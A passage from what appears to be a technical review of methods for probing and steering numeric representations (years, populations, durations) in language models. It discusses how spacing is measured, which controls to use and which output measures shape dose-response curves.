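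Modell's method jointly fits a function of the year and the weights that predict it, with a penalty on curvature. In Llama 2-7b, the most predictable function of the release year was very close to the year itself at every layer. This is better evidence for even spacing than a regression on the year, which assumes the spacing in advance. But the penalty is zero for a straight line, so the method favours even spacing when a curved function would do nearly as well. Linear probes can also read other functions of the year, each with its own direction and spacing.

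### The weakness of correlation as evidence

A high correlation between position and value does not show that the spacing is even, though researchers often cite one as support. The numbers 1 to 10 correlate with their squares at 0.97, although the last gap between the squares (19) is more than six times the first (3). They correlate with their logarithms at 0.95. The years from 1900 to 2000 correlate at 0.98 with a code based on the logarithm of their distance from 2025, although the midpoint of that code falls at 1969 instead of 1950.

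The correlations are high because a straight line captures the overall rise, which accounts for most of the variation in any steadily rising sequence. The evidence about spacing is in the line's errors. The best line through the squares of 1 to 10 leaves errors of 12, 4, −2, −6, −8, −8, −6, −2, 4 and 12. These are small beside a range of 99, but they form a smooth U, which random noise would hardly ever produce. A plot of the errors against the value is therefore more useful than the correlation.

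Noise also lowers a correlation, even when the spacing is even. An evenly spaced but noisy code might correlate with the value at 0.9, less than a noiseless code that follows the square. Averaging the activations for each value removes much of the noise and raises the correlation without changing the spacing. Spearman's rank correlation doesn't depend on spacing because it measures only order. It equals 1 for noiseless codes that follow the value, its square or its logarithm, so it can't distinguish between them.

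### Two methods, two spacings

AlQuabeh and colleagues measured order and spacing separately. They used the numbers from 1 to 20 and groups of 40 numbers around successive powers of ten, such as 981 to 1,020. Each prompt gave three examples of a random number followed by an equals sign and the same number, then the test number and a final equals sign. They saved the activation at the final equals sign and kept only the prompts for which the model then repeated the test number correctly. They projected these activations onto one dimension, using either principal components or partial least squares with the numbers as the target.

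They used Spearman's correlation to test order and a "scaling rate index" to measure spacing. To compute the index, they averaged the positions in each group and fitted a single ratio between each gap separating neighbouring groups and the gap before it. The index is 10 for even spacing in the value, 1 for a logarithmic code and less than 1 for a more compressed one. An index between 1 and 10 corresponds to a power law whose exponent is the base-10 logarithm of the index, so an index of 2 means an exponent of about 0.3.

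| Model | Order, principal components | Index, principal components | Order, partial least squares | Index, partial least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.93 |

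With principal components, four of the six models have their numbers in good order and an index near or below 1. With partial least squares, the index is higher in every model and well above 1 in most. In Llama-2-7B, for instance, each gap is 0.83 times the one before it with principal components and 2.62 times with partial least squares.

Some models don't fit this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first principal component barely preserves the order of the numbers, so its index means little. The spacing in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is less compressed than logarithmic with either method, and the spacing in GPT-2 Large is close to logarithmic even with partial least squares. The Mistral figure of 14.87 would mean that the spacing is more stretched than that of the numbers themselves, but its standard deviation across runs was 8.28.

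AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that partial least squares distorts the spacing by pulling it towards the target, while principal components preserve it. They suggest that linear probes, such as those of Zhu and colleagues, may miss the compression for the same reason. The tetrahedron shows that such a pull is possible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because they report each method at its best-fitting layer and these layers differ in all six models (8 and 1 in Pythia, for example). Part of the difference between the two methods' results may therefore come from the layers.

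They also ran both methods on random strings of letters with about as many tokens as the numbers, to check whether the models were representing only length. For partial least squares, they used each string's value as a base-26 number as the target. That target grows much faster with length than ordinary numbers do, yet the index for letters was between 0.88 and 0.97 in five of the six models. This suggests that the target does not determine the spacing by itself.

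The letter strings also help test whether the compression along the principal components comes only from the length of the numbers. This seems unlikely in four of the models, because the letter strings were poorly ordered (0.11 to 0.57). But in Pythia and Mistral their ordering score was 0.89, and Pythia's index was nearly the same for letters (0.53) as for numbers (0.54). The better argument that numbers are special is that the first component accounted for 31 to 60 per cent of their variance, compared with 16 to 24 per cent for letters.

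A second experiment used only partial least squares, on the birth years of celebrities. It grouped the answers into four equal divisions rather than powers of ten, so the index has a different scale. If the divisions had equal widths in years, even spacing would give an index of 1, not the 10 it gives for powers of ten. If they had equal numbers of people, and most celebrities in the data were born recently, the later groups would be closer together in time, and even spacing would give less than 1. Llama-3.1-8B had an order of 0.84 and an index of 0.50. The researchers interpret this index as high compression, but it is not evidence of a logarithmic code for years.

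The spacing of numbers in a model is defined only along a chosen direction. The averages lie on a curve through many dimensions, and projecting that curve onto different straight lines gives different spacings. There is some reason to consider principal components. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues studied nine models and found that those with less compressed spacing along the first component tended to compare numbers better. This correlation doesn't show that any of the models computes with that component. Some quantities may have no suitable line. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar found one-dimensional curves when a model could work out an ordered variable from the token itself, but higher-dimensional or incoherent arrangements when it had to combine information from several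 positions in the text.

For a steering experiment, the difference of means between the two ends of the range is a good first choice because it doesn't constrain where the values in between fall along the direction. Its encoding curve can then be compared with those from principal components and from a regression tested on held-out values. If the curves agree, the choice of direction matters little. If they disagree, each direction needs its own steering runs, because r(g(x)) = x holds only when r and g come from the same direction.

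### Choosing the target, or the whole geometry

By 2026 researchers were training probes directly on the logarithm. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* fits ridge regressions to the base-2 logarithm of numbers with two to nine digits, in seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B the median error was about 2.3 per cent on artificial comparison questions and 19 per cent on numbers in scientific papers, where R² was 0.51. The logarithm is a sensible target for numbers that range from tens to hundreds of millions, because the largest numbers would almost entirely determine the fit of a regression on the value itself. That justifies measuring errors as percentages, but it doesn't show that the model's own spacing is logarithmic. The paper reports no probes trained on a different target for comparison.

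Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare the rivals directly. Their method starts from a candidate rule for the distance between any two values, such as the difference between them, the difference between their logarithms, or the straight-line distance between two points on a semicircle. It has three steps:

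1. Classical multidimensional scaling turns the candidate distances into points in three dimensions, arranged so that the distances between points match the rule.
2. A ridge regression finds the linear map that brings the activations as close as possible to those points.
3. The map projects activations that were not in the fit, and a score called stress compares the resulting distances D with the candidate distances d. Stress is Σ(D − d)² / Σd², summed over all pairs, so lower is better.

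They report the negative logarithm of stress, so higher scores mean a better fit. In four instruction-tuned models, durations from one day to four years scored 2.7 to 3.3 with logarithmic spacing and 1.6 to 2.0 with even spacing. When they shuffled the labels, the logarithmic score fell to about 0.5, so the method does not give high scores regardless of the labels.

Shuffling destroys the order as well as the spacing, so it can't show which spacing is right. The second step is also an ordinary linear probe with several targets, and a separate map is fitted to each candidate geometry. The scores therefore measure how well a linear map can extract each geometry, not the shape the activations have on their own. Since the durations came from a fixed list of fewer than 40 expressions, a random split puts the same durations in the fitting and test data, and the map can again place a few averages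 anywhere. Tiblias and colleagues also point out that the durations on their list were spaced roughly logarithmically, so the compression may be an artefact of the dataset. Holding out whole durations for testing and adding more durations between one and four years would address both problems.

For events between 1900 and 2000, the best candidate in all four models was a semicircle with equal arcs for equal numbers of years. It scored 1.9 to 2.1, against 1.7 to 1.9 for a straight line with even spacing and 1.6 to 1.8 for one with logarithmic spacing. Logarithmic distance from the present was not among the candidates. If the semicircle is right, the years are evenly spaced along a curve, and no straight line in the plane of that curve can reproduce the spacing. Along the diameter, the years 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 would fall at −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1, so the middle gaps would be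 more than twice as long as the outer ones.

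## Checking that the model uses the direction and that order holds

An encoding curve describes where activations fall along the direction, but later layers may not use those positions. Two simpler steering checks should therefore come before any test of spacing. First, moving an activation along the direction should change the model's answer more than moving it equally far in random directions. If it doesn't, the shape of the response isn't worth measuring. Second, moving the activation farther along the direction should give a larger answer. Otherwise, positions along the direction don't even have a consistent order for later layers.

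The first check needs random moves because any large enough change to an activation alters the output, if only by damaging it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers the language a model writes in, uses random vectors scaled to the same length as the steering vector. In its space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the tested direction is typically about 0.02 or -0.02, so a random move hardly changes the position along the tested direction. Such small cosines also make the check easy to pass. If the output depended on a single direction, a candidate with a cosine of only 0.2 to it would have about nine times the effect of a typical random direction.

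### The first full test of order

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, ran the first full test of whether larger doses give larger answers. They call a property monotonically represented if there is one vector u such that, for any three entities with quantities q_h > q_i > q_j and activations x_h, x_i and x_j,

x_h − x_j = α_hj u and x_i − x_j = α_ij u, with α_hj > α_ij > 0.

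Under this definition, getting from the smallest quantity to the largest takes a larger multiple of u than getting from the smallest to the middle one. The definition doesn't specify how much larger, so it concerns only order. Taken literally, it also requires any two people's activations to differ only along u, which can't be true of people who differ in name, profession and nationality. The experiment tests a looser condition by adding growing multiples of u to a single activation and checking whether the answers grow too.

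The main experiments cover six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each, Heinzerling and Inui took 1,000 popular entities from Wikidata, asked Llama 2 13B for the value ("In what year was Karl Popper born?") and saved the activation at the last token of the name, about 30 per cent of the way through the layers. They used partial least squares to find directions that predict the model's own answers, whether or not those answers were true. Seven directions together predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. Elevation was the hardest to predict, with an R² of 0.43.

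For steering, they took one component at a time and applied 80 doses to each of 100 entities that had played no part in the fit. The doses covered the range of positions in the fitting data. For each entity they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the dose and the model's answer, and then averaged over the entities. The averages were 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The version that Heinzerling and Inui published at the ACL conference has the same design and the same four figures. (Longitude has an excuse, because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees.)

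Elevation had the worst fit of the six but one of the best steering results. Population had a fairly good fit, with an R² of 0.79, but a poor steering result. A probe's accuracy is therefore a bad guide to how well its direction will steer.

Heinzerling and Inui did not run the first check. They ran controls with shuffled labels and with random activations, but only for the regression, and never steered along random directions.

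### What a rank correlation cannot detect

Heinzerling and Inui print the model's answers about the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, for six components and 21 of the doses. The fifth component has the highest rank correlation of the six, at 0.98. These are its answers as the dose rises in equal steps from zero to the top of the range:

| Dose | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
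|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 1929 | 1957 | 1964 | 1968 | 1968 | 2012 | 2012 | 2012 |
| Change in years | – | 0 | 27 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the ten steps up leave the answer unchanged, and one adds 44 years. Going down, the first step lowers the answer from 1902 to 1882, the seventh lowers it to 1880, and the other eight leave it unchanged. In total, the ten steps up add 110 years, while the ten steps down remove only 22. The correlation is almost perfect even though the response is clearly uneven.

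The reason is that the answer never falls when the dose rises. For a sequence like that, only ties can pull Spearman's correlation below 1. If there are n doses, and they fall into groups of t doses that share an answer, then

ρ = √(1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(n³ − n)).

Here n is 21 and the groups have sizes 4, 6, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The sum is 312, n³ − n is 9,240, and ρ is 0.98. The formula does not use the years themselves, so the correlation would have been the same if the eight different answers had been consecutive years or years spaced a century apart.

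Ties lower ρ surprisingly little. Suppose a model gave only two answers, one for the lower ten doses and another for the upper eleven. The sum would be 2,310, a quarter of 9,240, and ρ would be √0.75, or 0.87. This is above the average for birth year and just below the average for elevation, so those averages can't rule out a direction that works like a switch. Popper's second component also has a ρ of 0.87. The answer rises from 1902 to 1955 over the upward steps but stays at 1902 for all ten downward steps.

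Large reversals can also have little effect on the correlation. Along the first component, the model's answer for Popper's birth year falls to 1619 at a dose of −0.4, stays there for three more steps, and then rises to 1888 at −0.8. The correlation is still 0.91, even though this last step in the "earlier" direction moved the answer 269 years later.

The results are similar for the population of the town of Zittau. The model's unedited answer is 40,000. One step up raises it to 10 million and five steps raise it to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth, while ten steps down lower it only to 12,000. The correlation is again 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that activation space is monotonic but not linear in this direction. The answers don't fit a logarithmic code either, since one step up multiplies the population by 250 and ten steps down divide it by only 3.3.

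Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the plateaus and jumps may come from the way numbers break into tokens and the frequency of certain numbers in the training text (one of the answers for Zittau is 1.3 billion, the population of China). A code that stores digits separately could also produce jumps. And since the model prints only one answer, its probabilities might be shifting steadily while the printed year stays the same. If each person's answer jumps at a different dose, averaging over people would produce a smooth curve that hides the jumps.

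Checking order properly means looking at each entity's answers separately and reporting the largest reversal, the share of steps that leave the answer unchanged, and the total movement on each side of zero. A rank correlation can supplement these figures but not replace them.

### Side effects on other quantities

A direction can pass both checks without being specific to birth year. It might stand for "a larger number" in general, or for "more recent", in which case steering along it would also change the model's answers about other properties. Heinzerling and Inui tested for this by steering along the direction for one property and asking the model about another. They tested every pairing of nine properties, adding area, the year an institution was founded and the year a person's career began.

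In Llama 2 13B, steering along the birth-year direction moved the start of a person's career as consistently as it moved the birth year, with a correlation of 0.84 for both. The population direction moved birth years (0.76) more consistently than it moved populations (0.65). All eight other directions moved birth years, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.77. The study has no random directions to compare against, so these eight correlations are its closest thing to a baseline, and 0.84 looks much less impressive next to them than next to zero.

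Heinzerling and Inui report that in Llama 2 13B the average effect was 0.85 on the intended property and 0.58 on the others. In Llama 2 7B the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. They take the larger gap in the 13B model as a sign that its directions are more specific. But the nine individual values they print for the intended properties in the 13B model average 0.74, not 0.85. With 0.74, the gap is about 0.16 in the 13B model and 0.12 in the 7B model, which is weak evidence that the two models differ.

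Some side effects are legitimate. If the model now treats Popper as born in 2012, it should also change its answer for his year of death, 1994. Heinzerling and Inui point out that latitude and population are correlated in the real world too. The most useful comparison is a quantity for the same person that has little to do with dates, such as height or number of children. If the model's answer for that quantity rises and falls with the dose, the direction probably represents the size of numbers in general.

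### Clear geometry in layers that hardly respond

Cacioli also steered along random directions, and the comparison shows why the layer matters. Of the study's seven registered hypotheses, only the first, on the distances between activations, held in both main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Each appeared in five carrier sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and Cacioli averaged the activations.

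The main analysis covered two models, three kinds of quantity and layers 16 to 31. In all 96 combinations, distances between activations followed differences in the logarithm better than plain differences. For numbers in Llama, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 with log differences, against 0.51 to 0.69 with plain differences. A rank correlation is more informative here than in Popper's case because it ranks gaps instead of positions, and the order of the gaps constrains the spacing. It still can't single out the logarithm. Cacioli concedes that any smooth compression would give similar correlations, and for durations a power law fitted better than the logarithm at 9 of the 16 layers in Llama. These are also distances through the whole activation space, not along one direction.

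For the steering test, Cacioli fitted a ridge regression to the logarithm of the numbers and pushed activations along the resulting direction, at four strengths, in 200 questions about which of two quantities is larger. Cacioli compared the results with those from ten random directions. The registered version of this test failed. Its questions used ordinary digits, and the models answered 97.6 and 99.4 per cent of them correctly, so steering had almost no room to change anything. Cacioli then repeated the test with harder questions, such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is more. Llama answered 78.6 per cent of these correctly.

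| Model and layer | Average change in the probability of an answer | Ratio to random directions | Effect of a larger dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 | Steady change |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest geometry) | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 | None |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 | Steady change |
| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest geometry) | 0.001 | 2.29 | None |

At layer 5 of Llama, the direction had about four times as much effect as a random one. At layer 23, where the distances followed the logarithm most closely, it had barely more effect than a random one. Cacioli interprets this as a dissociation between the layers where distances best fit the logarithm and the layers the model uses to make comparisons.

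We list two figures for layer 23 because the paper's table has 0.001 and its text has 0.011. The figure in the text agrees with the ratio of 1.22, since the text gives the effect of the random directions as 0.009. Neither figure suggests that the model uses the direction at that layer. An effect of 0.001 is practically nothing, and an effect of 0.011, though about two-fifths of the effect at layer 5, is close to that of random pushes.

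Mistral fits the pattern less well. Its ratio falls only from 2.85 to 2.29 between the two layers, although the effect becomes about ten times smaller. A ratio can be large even when both of its numbers are tiny, so a report should always give the effect along with the ratio.

These results call for caution, partly because the registered plan listed the comparison of layers only as an exploratory analysis. The steering direction is also one of many that would have fitted the 26 numbers perfectly, though Cacioli partly answers this by showing that the first principal component of the 26 averages also follows the logarithm. With only ten random directions for comparison, a direction could beat them all by luck one time in eleven. The lack of effect at layer 23 applies only to pushes along one straight line, and the later layers might read magnitude in some other way. Layer 5 is outside the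 96 combinations, so the evidence that distances are logarithmic and the evidence that the model uses the direction come from different parts of the network. Because the output was a choice between two options, the test can show that the output changes steadily with the dose, but not that larger doses make the model express larger numbers.

### Accurate probes on directions the model ignores

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, found an even wider gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. They asked models questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe read the day of the year from the activations with an R² of 0.98. When they set the activations' components along the probe's directions to zero, accuracy on the questions fell by 0.6 percentage points. Zeroing random directions instead had about the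 same effect. They also searched for the four dimensions whose removal would lower accuracy the most, and removing those took it from 42 per cent to zero.

The probe's directions were about 88 degrees from the damaging directions. Two random planes in 2,304 dimensions are 88.3 degrees apart on average, so the probe was no closer to the damaging directions than expected by chance. The same probe method also decoded day of the year from Pythia 1.4B before any training, with an R² of 0.956. Different dates already produce different activations in an untrained network, and a regression with enough weights can arrange them in order.

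This is strong evidence that good decoding does not imply use, but weaker evidence about steering. Removal tests whether the model needs a direction. If the date is also stored elsewhere in the activation, removing one copy changes little, while moving that copy might still shift the answer. The search was also designed to find directions whose removal does damage, and some of them may have nothing to do with dates. Several of the features closest to these directions respond to forms of the verb "to be". However, Fadnavis and colleagues checked 240 unrelated prompts, where the average drop was about a thirteenth as large. The paper also gives two different layers for its main experiment, layer 20 in the introduction and layer 1 in the results section. At layer 1, the model has barely begun to process the question.

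Finally, the probe read a date, but the model had to produce a duration. With birth years, the probe and the answer involve the same quantity, and the outcome depends on how one fits the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used Heinzerling and Inui's data on 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They gave Llama-2-7B the text "[name] was born in 19" and computed the expected next digit, which is the decade. To steer, they replaced the position of one person's activation along the direction with that of another person's, then measured how far the new answer was from the second person's decade.

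The ordinary least-squares probe fit the 8,000 people best, explaining 93 per cent of the variance in birth year, but swapping positions along its direction left the typical error at 3.7 decades, the same as with no swap. A ridge probe explained only 75 per cent of the variance, but swaps along its direction cut the typical error to 2.7 decades. Swaps along a direction trained on swap results, without regard to decoding, cut it to 2.5 decades. The ridge direction was 26 degrees from this trained direction, and the least-squares direction was 85 degrees from it.

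The explanation is a short piece of algebra. If the analyst describes activations by their principal components, the weight that ridge regression puts on each component is

w = cov/(σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the component's covariance with the birth year, σ² is its variance, λ is the penalty and n is the number of people. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a real covariance of 1 with the birth year (scaled to have variance 1). Its least-squares weight is 0.25. Suppose another has a variance of only 0.0001 and no real relation to the birth year. In a sample of 8,000, chance alone typically gives it a covariance of about 0.0001, and dividing by the tiny variance gives it a weight of about 1.1. The meaningless component then counts for more than four times as much as the real one. With the penalty that Emneby and colleagues found best, λ =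 10,000, λ/n is 1.25. The weights become 0.19 and 0.00009, and the direction points almost entirely along the real component.

In Llama, the least-squares probe did much worse than the ridge probe on new people, so testing on them would have exposed the problem. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, least squares decoded unseen sequences about ten times more accurately than ridge regression, and steering along its directions still had no effect. Held-out accuracy therefore can't replace checking that the model uses the direction.

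Emneby and colleagues recommend fitting ridge probes with a range of penalties and keeping the one with the best steering results. As the penalty grows, the ridge direction approaches that of one-component partial least squares, which for two equal groups of people is the difference of means. In Llama the best penalty was too small to reach that limit, so it is worth comparing a difference of means with a few ridge probes. Choosing the penalty this way makes it more likely that the model responds to the direction, but the regression target still affects the spacing. Even the best ridge probe left errors of 2.7 decades, which means that much of what determines the answer lies outside the direction.

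### Choosing the layer and the token

It is also better to choose the layer and token position by steering at a grid of them and seeing where the answers move. Fadnavis and colleagues used the layer where the probe was most accurate, which Cacioli's results suggest can be a poor choice. Heinzerling and Inui steered at a grid for birth years in Llama 2 7B. The correlation between dose and answer was highest, at 0.99, for edits at the last token of the name or the one after it, between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through the layers. At the final layer it was zero for every token they tried, presumably because no later computation could carry the change from those tokens to the answer. Emneby and colleagues independently found that swaps worked best at layer 8 of the same model's 32 layers, which is within the same 20 to 40 per cent range.

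Intervening at too early a layer is risky. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a "year" subspace in the model OLMo2-7B by swapping activations between prompts and checking whether the tense of the next verb changed as predicted. In early layers, the swaps succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time even when the new activation came from a four-digit number that was not a year in its own sentence. The subspace in those layers seems to encode that a number looks like a year, whatever its role. An experimenter changing a birth year should check that the chosen layer distinguishes years from other numbers of the same form.

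An edit at the final token of the prompt may change the answer without changing the model's representation of the quantity in the question, because the model's prediction comes directly from that token. In its experiments on calendar arithmetic, *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) intervenes separately on the tokens that carry the input and on the final token. For a birth-year direction, the edit belongs at the person's name, or wherever the experimenter measured the encoding curve.

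One token can also represent different quantities at different layers. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses prompts that ask which month comes as long after May as March comes after January. At the last token, the part of the activation that depends on the first two months influences the answer in the middle layers. The part that depends on all three months influences it in later layers, and is arranged by the correct answer, July, only from layer 18 onward. A direction fitted at that token would therefore represent the interval at one layer and the answer at another.

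A test of spacing should avoid two features of Heinzerling and Inui's grid. First, they chose the location by the same measure they later reported, on the same property, which introduces a mild selection bias into the birth-year result. Emneby and colleagues also fitted and tested on the same people. The remedy is to choose the layer, token and penalty on one set of people and run the final test on another. Second, Heinzerling and Inui edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once, because later layers can partly undo an edit at a single place. This is reasonable when the aim is to change the model's answer, but each layer passes most of its input on to the next, so edits at five layers can add up. The nominal dose then no longer equals the distance the activation has moved. A response curve needs edits at one layer and one token, or a measurement of the activation's position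 after the last edit.

### Choosing the controls

The first comparison is with random directions of the same length, and there should be more than ten of them. Fadnavis and colleagues used at least 25 random subspaces for each comparison, so the chance of beating all of them by luck is at most 1 in 26. With 99, it is 1 in 100. Each random direction should get the same doses, on the same prompts, as the direction under test.

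Moves of equal length can still differ in how unusual they are. In Emneby and colleagues' data, activations had a variance of 3.83 along the best ridge direction and 25,570 along the first principal component. A move of 4 units is therefore about two standard deviations along the ridge direction, but only a fortieth of one along the principal component. A second set of controls can match the moves in standard deviations instead. The swaps in that study do something similar, since they only impose positions that real people's activations had.

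Another control repeats the fitting procedure with meaningless labels. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), Zhu and colleagues trained the same probe to predict a random number of similar length that was not in the question. This probe did much worse than the one trained on the real numbers, which suggests that the real probe's accuracy came from information in the activations. A further test is to steer along the direction found with meaningless labels. If the answers move as much as they do along the real direction, the effect comes from the fitting method or the size of the edit.

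Directions for other quantities are the most demanding comparison, because steering along the population direction also affects birth years. The experimenter should steer along several such directions while asking for the birth year, and steer along the birth-year direction while asking for several other quantities, using the same measure of effect throughout. To support a claim about birth years, the birth-year direction should move birth years more than random vectors do and clearly more than the population direction does. It should also move populations clearly less than it moves birth years.

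## Choosing the output measure for a dose–response curve

Once steering along a direction has passed the checks on effect and order, the experimenter can plot the model's response against the dose. The response has to be a single number, but a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and there are several ways to turn those probabilities into one number. Some of them bend the curve, so the plotted response can level off after a few steps even if each step has the same effect inside the model.

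Four output measures are common:

- The decoded answer is what the model prints, such as "1929". Heinzerling and Inui used this.
- The expected value is the average of a list of candidate answers, each weighted by its probability. Emneby and colleagues computed it for the decade digit.
- The log-odds between two answers are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
- A judge's rating is a score that a second language model gives to the text. It suits quantities that the text doesn't state as a number, such as how formal it is.

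A model computes a score, called a logit, for each token and assigns the token a probability proportional to e raised to that logit. The log-odds between two tokens therefore equal the difference between their logits.

### Two possible answers

Suppose we ask a model whether a person was born after 1950, and each steering step raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1. If the log-odds are L, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Starting from even odds, three steps take L from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, and the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The first step adds 23 percentage points, the second 15 and the third 7. The probability curve flattens only because a probability can't exceed 1.

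For a small step, the probability p changes by p(1 − p) times the change in log-odds. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.95. So a push that changes the log-odds equally for two people changes the probability much more for a person the model is undecided about than for one it is nearly certain about. Cacioli's first steering test failed for a similar reason, because it used questions that the models nearly always got right.

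A straight line in probability would be just as misleading. When the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps, the log-odds rise by 0.41, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.81.

### Many possible answers

With a list of candidate answers x, such as years, let p(x) be their unsteered probabilities. Suppose that steering with dose α adds αx to the logit of each candidate, so that later years gain more than earlier ones. The new probabilities are

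p_α(x) = p(x)e^(αx) / Z(α), where Z(α) = Σ p(x)e^(αx).

The expected value is E(α) = Σ x p_α(x), which equals Z′(α)/Z(α). Differentiating gives

E′(α) = Z″(α)/Z(α) − (Z′(α)/Z(α))².

The first term is the average of x² and the second is the square of the average of x, so their difference is the variance of the output distribution. Equal steps in dose therefore change the expected value equally only where that variance stays constant. For example, two answers numbered 0 and 1 have a variance of p(1 − p), which changes with p.

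To see how much the measure matters, suppose a model has to predict the decade digit after "born in 19" and initially assigns each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Each steering step adds 0.25 times each digit's value to that digit's logit.

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded digit | Tie | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Expected digit | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Variance | 8.25 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
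| Log-odds of 9 against 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 9 |
| Probability of 7 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The same four steps make the decoded digit switch suddenly, the expected digit level off, the log-odds change linearly, and the probability of 7 rise and then fall. We cannot tell from any of these curves how the model spaces decades along the direction.

The variance stays constant if the unsteered answers follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 10 years, adding αx to the logits shifts the distribution by 100α years without widening it, so the expected year rises linearly with α. If the spread grows with the answer, the response curves upwards. For example, if the unsteered answers follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, then E′ = E and the expected value grows exponentially. It would also do so under a logarithmic code, but here the curve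 comes only from the model's greater uncertainty about larger numbers.

This explanation is easy to test because the same probabilities give both the expected value and the variance. If the expected value's rate of change divided by the variance is the same at every dose, the changing variance is enough to explain the bend. If this ratio varies, steering is not adding a fixed multiple of x to each logit. When steering instead adds αM(x) for some other function M, the expected value changes with α at a rate equal to the covariance of x and M(x).

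Expected values can also be misleading when the candidates cover a wide range. If a model assigns probability 0.99 to a town having 10,000 inhabitants and 0.01 to it having 10 million, the expected population is 109,900. The median or the average logarithm is a better summary here.

The decoded answer has the opposite weakness, because it ignores everything except the most likely candidate. In the bell-curve example, suppose one round year has an extra 1 added to its logit. The model prints that year as long as the centre of the curve is within 14 years of it, and then the printed year jumps by 14. The expected year stays within half a year of its value without the extra 1. The plateaus and jumps in the printed answers for Karl Popper could have arisen this way.

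### Why log-odds are often straight

Log-odds between two answers are the measure most likely to give a straight line. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive this from four assumptions:

- An activation v is a weighted sum of concept directions.
- Those directions are nearly perpendicular to one another.
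- The model's log-odds for a concept with direction d are k d·v + b, where k and b are constants.
- The concept is binary, so the model either shows it or doesn't.

Steering with strength m replaces v with v + md, and the log-odds become

k d·(v + md) + b = (k d·v + b) + k‖d‖²m.

The added term is proportional to m and doesn't contain v, so each equal step in m raises the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt. The probability follows the S-shaped logistic curve.

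The formula was tested by asking Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements and measuring the probability of the answer that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The tests varied the steering strength and put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. At held-out steering strengths, the predictions of a model with four fitted parameters correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

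This is good evidence for an S-shaped curve, but weaker evidence that the log-odds are exactly linear. Part of the variation the model predicts comes from the number of examples, not from steering. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the model to averages over many questions, which they say it fits better than the raw data. They restricted the main analysis to steering strengths at which the behaviour kept changing in one direction (−3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others). With stronger steering, the probability drifted back to chance (0.5). In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

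Even an exactly linear dose–response curve would not show that equal distances stand for equal differences in the quantity. The third assumption makes the log-odds a linear function of the activation, so they are linear in the dose along every direction, even a random one, and only the slope differs. A straight line is therefore evidence about how the later layers convert the activation into log-odds.

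The derivation does not use the spacing of real inputs. The first of the two earlier models places the birth years 1900, 1910 and 1920 at positions 0, 1 and 2, and the second places them at 0, 1.7 and 2. If both models raise the log-odds of "born after 1950" by 1 for each unit of position, their steering curves are identical straight lines. Yet one unit corresponds to 10 years throughout the first model, while in the second it corresponds to about 6 years between 1900 and 1910 and about 33 years between 1910 and 1920.

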